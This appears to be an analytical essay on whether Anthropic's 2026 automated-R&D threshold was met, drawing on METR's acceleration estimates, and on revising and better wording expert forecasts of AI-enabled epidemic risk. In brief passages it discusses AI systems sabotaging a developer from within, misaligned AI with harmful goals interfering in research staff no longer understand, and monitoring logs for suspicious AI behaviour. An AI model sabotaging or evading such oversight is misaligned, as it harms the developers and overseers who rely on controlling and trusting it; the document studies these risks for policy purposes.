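By August 2026, the main question was whether trends in Anthropic's models showed a doubling. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, rated the risk from automated research as "low". It assessed the company's models as of July 15, a week after the latest version of the threshold took effect. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company as noticeably less confident about this risk than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

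In the public version, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Leading indicators are signs of faster research that appear before the resulting models have taken the benchmarks. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

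METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because in the policy's example a factor of 1.97 would mean a yearly gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart.

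METR nevertheless agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold by then, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. So METR didn't treat crossing the threshold, which it called an "early warning threshold", as proof of high risk. This matters for a forecaster who had assumed that a catastrophe would become likely as soon as Anthropic crossed it.

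METR made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The table compares progress since October 2025 with the pace over the preceding 19 months.

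| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

If the interval in the first row is a fair guide to the probabilities, the true figure has roughly a 40% chance of being above 2. But Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows the effect of other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Ten points on the index may represent more progress at one level than at another, so if the points gained per year double, ability isn't necessarily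 growing twice as fast.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make its later progress look too fast and count against a doubling at Anthropic. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's own trend over the combined one.

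Outsiders who looked only at released models would also have struggled to see the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a recent system card had put the pace at about 1.7 times, and that adding unreleased models raised this to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

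### Whether METR's figures met the definition

METR's assessment doesn't quite establish Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because METR's baseline differs from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed much. Progress at Anthropic was relatively slow for part of METR's baseline period, and a faster baseline would give a lower ratio of recent to baseline progress.

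The threshold may be even harder to meet under the other comparison, with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and its actual pace would be only about 1.7 times that. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be double what it would be without AI.

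This calculation assumes that the contributions can be added together, and METR considers the 80% very uncertain. Still, two people could accept all of METR's numbers and disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold, just because one used the past as the baseline and the other used a present without AI. The policy requires both comparisons, but the second will always depend on a guess, because nobody can observe the present without AI.

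Outsiders can't resolve this with the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

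That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details private, since publishing them could cause the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to warn about. But withholding them leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from the company and declined it. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

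### The November determination

In documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In its first filing, on October 26, it said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A week later, it warned in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and added that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

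In the second amendment, on November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. It also didn't consider the model close to replacing all its researchers.

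The two statements can both be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's expected pace of research. The policy's wording allows Anthropic to meet the threshold by expecting a doubling, even if no current model meets it.

Using expectations makes sense for this threshold because a benchmark result reflects research that finished months earlier. A company that waited for clear proof in the trend might already have used the faster process to train the next model by the time the proof appeared. In its filing, Anthropic described much of the evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". It also admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration, which is another reason not to wait.

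An expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing them. Someone whose risk estimate assumed a measured doubling therefore can't treat the November determination as satisfying that condition, though it is good evidence that the company expects the condition to be met soon.

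The setting also affects how to read the announcement. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose a risk it knows about and a commercial reason to tell investors that its research is speeding up. Neither motive makes the determination wrong. But two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which is odd for a threshold the company had spent two years defining.

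### Whether the old safeguards still fit

A company that had fully prepared for the entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, would still lack much of the security Anthropic recommends for the current one. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, partly because, it said, the dangers at AI R&D-4 mostly came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within and generally didn't depend on anyone stealing the model's weights. That may have been fair for an AI doing junior research. For the current threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers protect models against theft by well-resourced attackers, and against malicious employees with the highest levels of access.

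Dropping AI R&D-4 removed less protection than the table of wordings suggests, because the duty to address a model's own harmful goals now falls mainly under a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. That threshold applies once it is plausible that heavily used AI systems could carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects, even if AI hasn't doubled the pace of research.

Under the policy, Anthropic's own plan for automated research includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development that AI systems check for suspicious behaviour, and better tests of its safeguards. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, seven months before the determination. It doesn't promise to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry unilaterally, and reaching the threshold doesn't automatically require it to stop development.

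Anthropic's duty to get outside reviews of its Risk Reports is hard to apply to a threshold met by expectation. A review is required if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses this threshold. By November, the company had met the threshold but didn't think its newest model had. On a strict reading, Anthropic could announce that it had met the threshold without having a model that requires the review.

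Another duty fits the determination better. If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or will do so imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty covers future models, but it depends on what competitors are doing, which outsiders may find as hard to establish as Anthropic's own progress.

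The February judgment of "very low" risk was about Opus 4.6 and full automation, so it can't be used to judge whether a large but partial acceleration is dangerous. The August judgment of "low" risk did account for acceleration, but it covered models as of July 15. METR agreed with it, which is reassuring about those models but much less so about the unnamed future models behind the November determination.

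### More accurate, easier to avoid, or both

The March 2025 split made the threshold more accurate, because automating junior research and transforming the pace of progress are different abilities. Preparing for them separately is sensible. The split also kept a lower level that a model could reach well before any dramatic acceleration in progress.

Of all the changes, removing that lower level in February 2026 looks most like avoidance. Anthropic had just written that it was struggling to rule the level out, and the rewrite meant it no longer had to. There was a good argument for the change, since the ability to replace a junior researcher is only loosely connected to the pace of progress. But Anthropic still concedes in the policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible", and the entry-level threshold was earlier and possibly easier to measure.

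The April clarification made the threshold both more accurate and harder to reach. Progress in AI is closer to the feared outcome than researchers' productivity is, and the original phrase about two years of progress in one already suggested that meaning. But staff had been reporting doubled output since Opus 4.5, so anyone who read the February version as referring to productivity and took the survey at face value would have thought the company had already reached the threshold.

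The July change made the threshold match runaway self-improvement more closely, but it also excluded a situation that could still be dangerous. If a developer depended on AI for most of its research just to maintain a steady pace, its staff might understand little of the work, and an AI with harmful goals would have many chances to interfere. The threshold for misaligned AI may cover this case, but the automated research threshold is not a good measure of loss of oversight.

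The July change probably didn't decide the result, although its timing looks suspicious because Anthropic's central estimate was just below two a week later. The change ruled out a case in which progress was steady or slowing, but Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Anthropic also declared the threshold met in November, even though it could have pointed to its newest model and waited. It would hardly have done that if it had revised the wording only to avoid the threshold, though the declaration had fewer consequences by then, because the policy no longer tied the threshold to a binding list of safeguards.

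## Revise the estimate and write the next one

The 2025 experts put the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 1.5% if a model met the VCT bar, and o3 met it that April. Later that year, Parry and colleagues asked a new panel to estimate the risk in 2028 without assuming anything about AI. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the Active Site trial.

If the new panel had known about o3 and agreed with the earlier experts, its first answer should have been about 1.5%.

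### Why the later forecasts were so much lower

Chance is an unlikely explanation. At most a quarter of the new panel gave a figure above 1%, so the median would have to be badly off if the true value were 1.5%. The slight difference in outcomes makes the gap harder to explain, because Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which can only raise the risk.

The new panel may simply have contained more people who tend to give low estimates. The 1.5% came from experts alone, while 30 of the 77 people on the new panel were superforecasters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* analyses a 2022 tournament in which the 89 superforecasters generally gave lower figures for biological risks than the 80 experts did. But in the 2025 survey, the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. The two panels also gave similar answers, 1.25% and 1.3%,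 when asked to suppose that half of beginners could do difficult laboratory work with AI. If the new panel tended to give lower estimates, its answer to that question should have been lower too.

The same comparison is evidence against safeguards being the main explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI had added protections against biological misuse by the later survey, and the forecasters may have expected more by 2028. But those protections would make it harder for beginners to misuse AI, so they should have lowered the 1.3% as well.

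The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about the virology test. Some of the new panel may not have known that a model had met the threshold, although the Institute had published the result in July 2025 and most of the panel worked in biosecurity or virology. Others may have known and thought the result had little bearing on the risk. If the 2025 experts had imagined AI advancing rapidly in every field, forecasters in late 2025 could see whether it had.

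Forecasters' risk estimates seem to depend on how fast AI progresses in general. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 5% if it progresses rapidly. This fivefold increase matches the one for the VCT. The harms are very different, so the match could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that the 2025 experts treated the test result as a sign of rapid progress in general.

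Discounting the test probably explains more of the gap than ignorance of the result does. New survey questions could separate the explanations:

| Possible explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Different people | Both panels' answers to both sets of questions |
| Different outcome | One panel's answers to both definitions |
| Not knowing about o3 | Answers from two random halves of a panel, only one of which hears about o3 first |
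| Discounting the test | Estimates of what the risk would be if no model had met the bar |
| Expected safeguards | Separate estimates with and without safeguards |

Asking the 2025 experts again would provide the most useful data. The Institute planned to do this but doesn't appear to have published any results. Parry and colleagues questioned the same people twice, but the news in between was the laboratory trial, so their survey can't show how anyone reacted to the VCT result. Until the 2025 panel answers again, it would be a mistake to quote the 1.5% as what experts now believe.

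### A revision of the 1.5%

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a Bayesian approach that starts with an expert's estimate and updates it with results from new evaluations. The inputs below are illustrative, and readers with different views can replace them and redo the calculation.

Suppose a forecaster starts with the 1.5% and thinks the risk would have been 0.2% if no model had met the bar. The other 1.3 percentage points are the added risk, and evidence about models changes only this part.

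In the earlier example, the forecaster considered two routes to the score and put the risk at 1.6% after general improvement and 0.6% after narrow training. Subtracting the 0.2% leaves added risks of 1.4% and 0.4%. The evidence on o3 favours general improvement, so the forecaster gives that route a 95% probability. The added risk is then 0.95 × 1.4% + 0.05 × 0.4%, or 1.35%.

**Hands-on trials.** Suppose the added risk is 1.6 times this figure if models at least double beginners' odds of finishing the laboratory work, and 0.4 times if they don't. The forecaster had thought these outcomes equally likely, so the two multipliers averaged to 1. The Active Site trial lowers the chance of a doubling to about 30%. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice. METR adds that a trial can underestimate what people achieve outside it, because participants may be slow to learn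 to use the models and other developers may need months to build tools around them. The forecaster settles on 40%, which multiplies the added risk by 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.88.

**Safeguards.** In the influenza scenario of the 2025 survey, the full set of safeguards cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Subtracting the 0.2% baseline from both figures leaves about a fifth of the added risk. But the full set included keeping model weights private, and people can already download capable models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can adapt them in private, outside any regulation. The leading companies' filters still help, so the forecaster assumes that 70% of the added risk remains.

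The revised estimate is 0.2% + 1.35% × 0.88 × 0.7, or about 1.0%. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others keep their middle values:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Revised estimate, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the score came from general improvement | 50% | 95% | 100% | 0.8% to 1.1% |
| Chance that models at least double beginners' odds | 10% | 40% | 80% | 0.7% to 1.5% |
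| Added risk compared with what the experts assumed about safeguards | 20% | 70% | 167% | 0.4% to 2.2% |

The 167% assumes that when the experts answered 1.5%, they gave the full set of safeguards an even chance of being in place. Their figure for the added risk was then the average of the added risk without safeguards and a fifth of that amount, which is 60% of the added risk without safeguards. If there turn out to be no effective safeguards, the added risk is 100/60, or 167%, of their figure.

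Safeguards therefore move the estimate most, partly because that row combines uncertainty about how well the safeguards work with uncertainty about what the experts assumed. Asking the experts what they assumed would remove the second uncertainty.

The estimate is 0.3% with all three inputs at their lowest and 3.4% with all three at their highest. Such extremes are unlikely if the inputs are independent. Murray and colleagues account for this in their risk models by giving each input a range and having a computer draw many random combinations. A smaller version is enough here. If each input has a 50% chance of taking its middle value and a 25% chance of taking each of the others, the average is about 1.1%, which the forecaster should use as the single probability. There is about a one-in-five chance that a forecaster who knew the right inputs would estimate more than 1.5%.

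An open model could raise the estimate that high. Suppose the experts had been counting on safeguards as described above, and then a developer releases a model as good as o3 that anyone can download. If nothing else prevents misuse, the estimate rises to 2.2%, even though the trial is still evidence against a large benefit to beginners. If a new trial then raised the chance of a doubling to 80%, the estimate would reach about 3.3%.

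The later panel's figures are low by comparison. Its first median matches the result with every input at its lowest value, and its second, 0.2%, implies no added risk. A forecaster might reasonably move their estimate some way towards the panel's. But the 0.2% already reflects the Active Site trial, so averaging it with the revised estimate counts that trial twice.

### How to write a condition that lasts

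Much of the guesswork in this revision came from details that the 2025 question left open. Adding them takes more of the experts' scarce time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few experts know both AI development and the field at risk, and that surveying them is expensive. Some participants suggested professional forecasters as a partial substitute, but others doubted that forecasters would know enough about such a technical subject.

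**A better condition would describe the ability and use several tests of it.** The 2025 condition mentioned only a score. A new one could require a model to pass, say, two of three tests. If each test has a 20% chance of passing a model that lacks the ability, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two do so is about 10%. The benefit would be smaller in practice because scores on many benchmarks rise together, according to METR. More tests also cost more. METR estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, $2.9 million.

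The next estimate should require fresh questions, and these need a new expert baseline, or nobody can tell whether they are as hard as the old ones. The cheapest solution is probably to write twice as many questions as the test needs, give them all to the experts at the start, and keep half of them sealed. But the sealed half then goes unused for months or years, and some of it may be out of date by then.

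**The estimate should state who can use the model and with which safeguards.** The kind of safeguard also matters. According to Mueller and Donoughe, SecureBio has supplied lists of dangerous topics that developers use to filter training data. This filtering reduces the model's ability, so a test can detect its effect. A filter on the model's answers leaves the ability available to anyone who gets past the filter.

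The drawback of a very specific condition is that it may never be met exactly. In the 2026 survey, the Institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Institute didn't count this because both models had already been released. Anyone who had planned around that forecast would have had to decide whether the suspension was close enough to the condition to matter.

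**Asking for estimates by route** would have given the revision real figures in place of the invented 1.6% and 0.6%. But the 2025 survey was already very long, and splitting its thirteen scenarios by two routes and two levels of safeguards would have turned 13 estimates into 52. It is better to ask about fewer scenarios. A question about routes should also include "some other way" as an option, with a promise to ask again if that happens.

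**Measures closer to the harm are preferable.** Righetti's condition, which depends on how many more people can make a virus, is a good example, but trial results take a long time. METR also points out that the Active Site trial tested only one kind of threat, help for novices, and that a trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder to run.

A survey can combine both kinds of measure in a conditional tree. This forecasting method breaks a distant question into earlier events that would change people's minds, and asks for an estimate on each branch. The first branch might be whether a model passes the written tests, and the next whether beginners do much better with it in a laboratory. Forecasters would then already have an estimate for what happened in 2025, when a model passed the test and the trial found no large benefit.

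Question trees grow quickly, so it helps to know which questions to include. *CruxBench* (2026) tests how well AI models think up such questions. It scores each question by how much its answer changes beliefs about the final outcome, using forecasts made just before and just after the answer arrives. The 2025 experts expected a "yes" on the VCT to raise the risk by 1.2 percentage points, so it looks like an excellent question. But nobody has published what they believed after o3's result. If the later panel is any guide, the answer may have changed their beliefs very little.

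**Each estimate should have an expiry date.** An estimate's condition is written for the circumstances of the time, and these gradually change, for example when people try the models in a laboratory or cheap open models catch up. After the expiry date, people can still use the old figure as a starting point, as in the revision above, but shouldn't quote it unrevised. Shorter expiry periods mean paying for more surveys, and a gap between surveys could leave a government with no valid estimate when it needs one. A year or two seems about right for AI, though this is a guess.

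**Researchers should decide in advance when to ask the experts again.** If they return to the panel only after alarming news, they will collect mostly upward revisions, so they should ask on fixed dates as well as after a model meets the condition. Some experts will drop out. Parry and colleagues got 65 of their 77 forecasters to answer again after only three months, and the same rate would leave 39 of the 46 experts from 2025. The Institute's 2026 survey was the ninth round of a standing panel, and repeating a question there might be cheaper than running a new survey.

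Forecasters should also register their predictions before a trial reports its results. Active Site asked for such predictions in August 2025, including predictions of how different results would change forecasts of biological risk. Without these records, people could have said afterwards that they had expected beginners to struggle. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls for repeating such trials regularly to track changes in the models and their users. The same forecasters could register new predictions each time.

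### One question, before and after

The 2025 question on the virology test, in paraphrase, was roughly this:

> How likely is a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, if a model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT in the first quarter of 2026?

A version for a January 2027 survey could read as follows. Respondents would have to give ten numbers instead of the original's one plus a baseline, so a survey would have room for only a few questions like it.

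> Suppose that by the end of 2027 a model can work out why virology experiments fail at least as well as the best of five teams of virologists, meaning that it equals or beats that team on two of three named tests, with sealed questions and an outside examiner. (1) How likely is this to happen by each of three routes: general improvement, training aimed at this type of question, and any other way? (2) If it happens through general improvement, how likely is it that people cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000 people in 2029, first if only the developer can run the model and outside testers rarely get past its filters, and then if anyone can download it? (3) What are both answers if the developer trained the model on this type of question instead? (4) What are both answers if the model met the condition through general improvement and a randomised trial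 has also found that 25% of beginners complete a set of core laboratory tasks with its help and 5% without it? (5) How likely is the epidemic if no model meets the condition by the end of 2027? Your answers expire at the end of 2028. We will ask you again in January 2028, and also within two months of any model meeting the condition. If one meets it in a way you didn't expect, we will ask you about that too.
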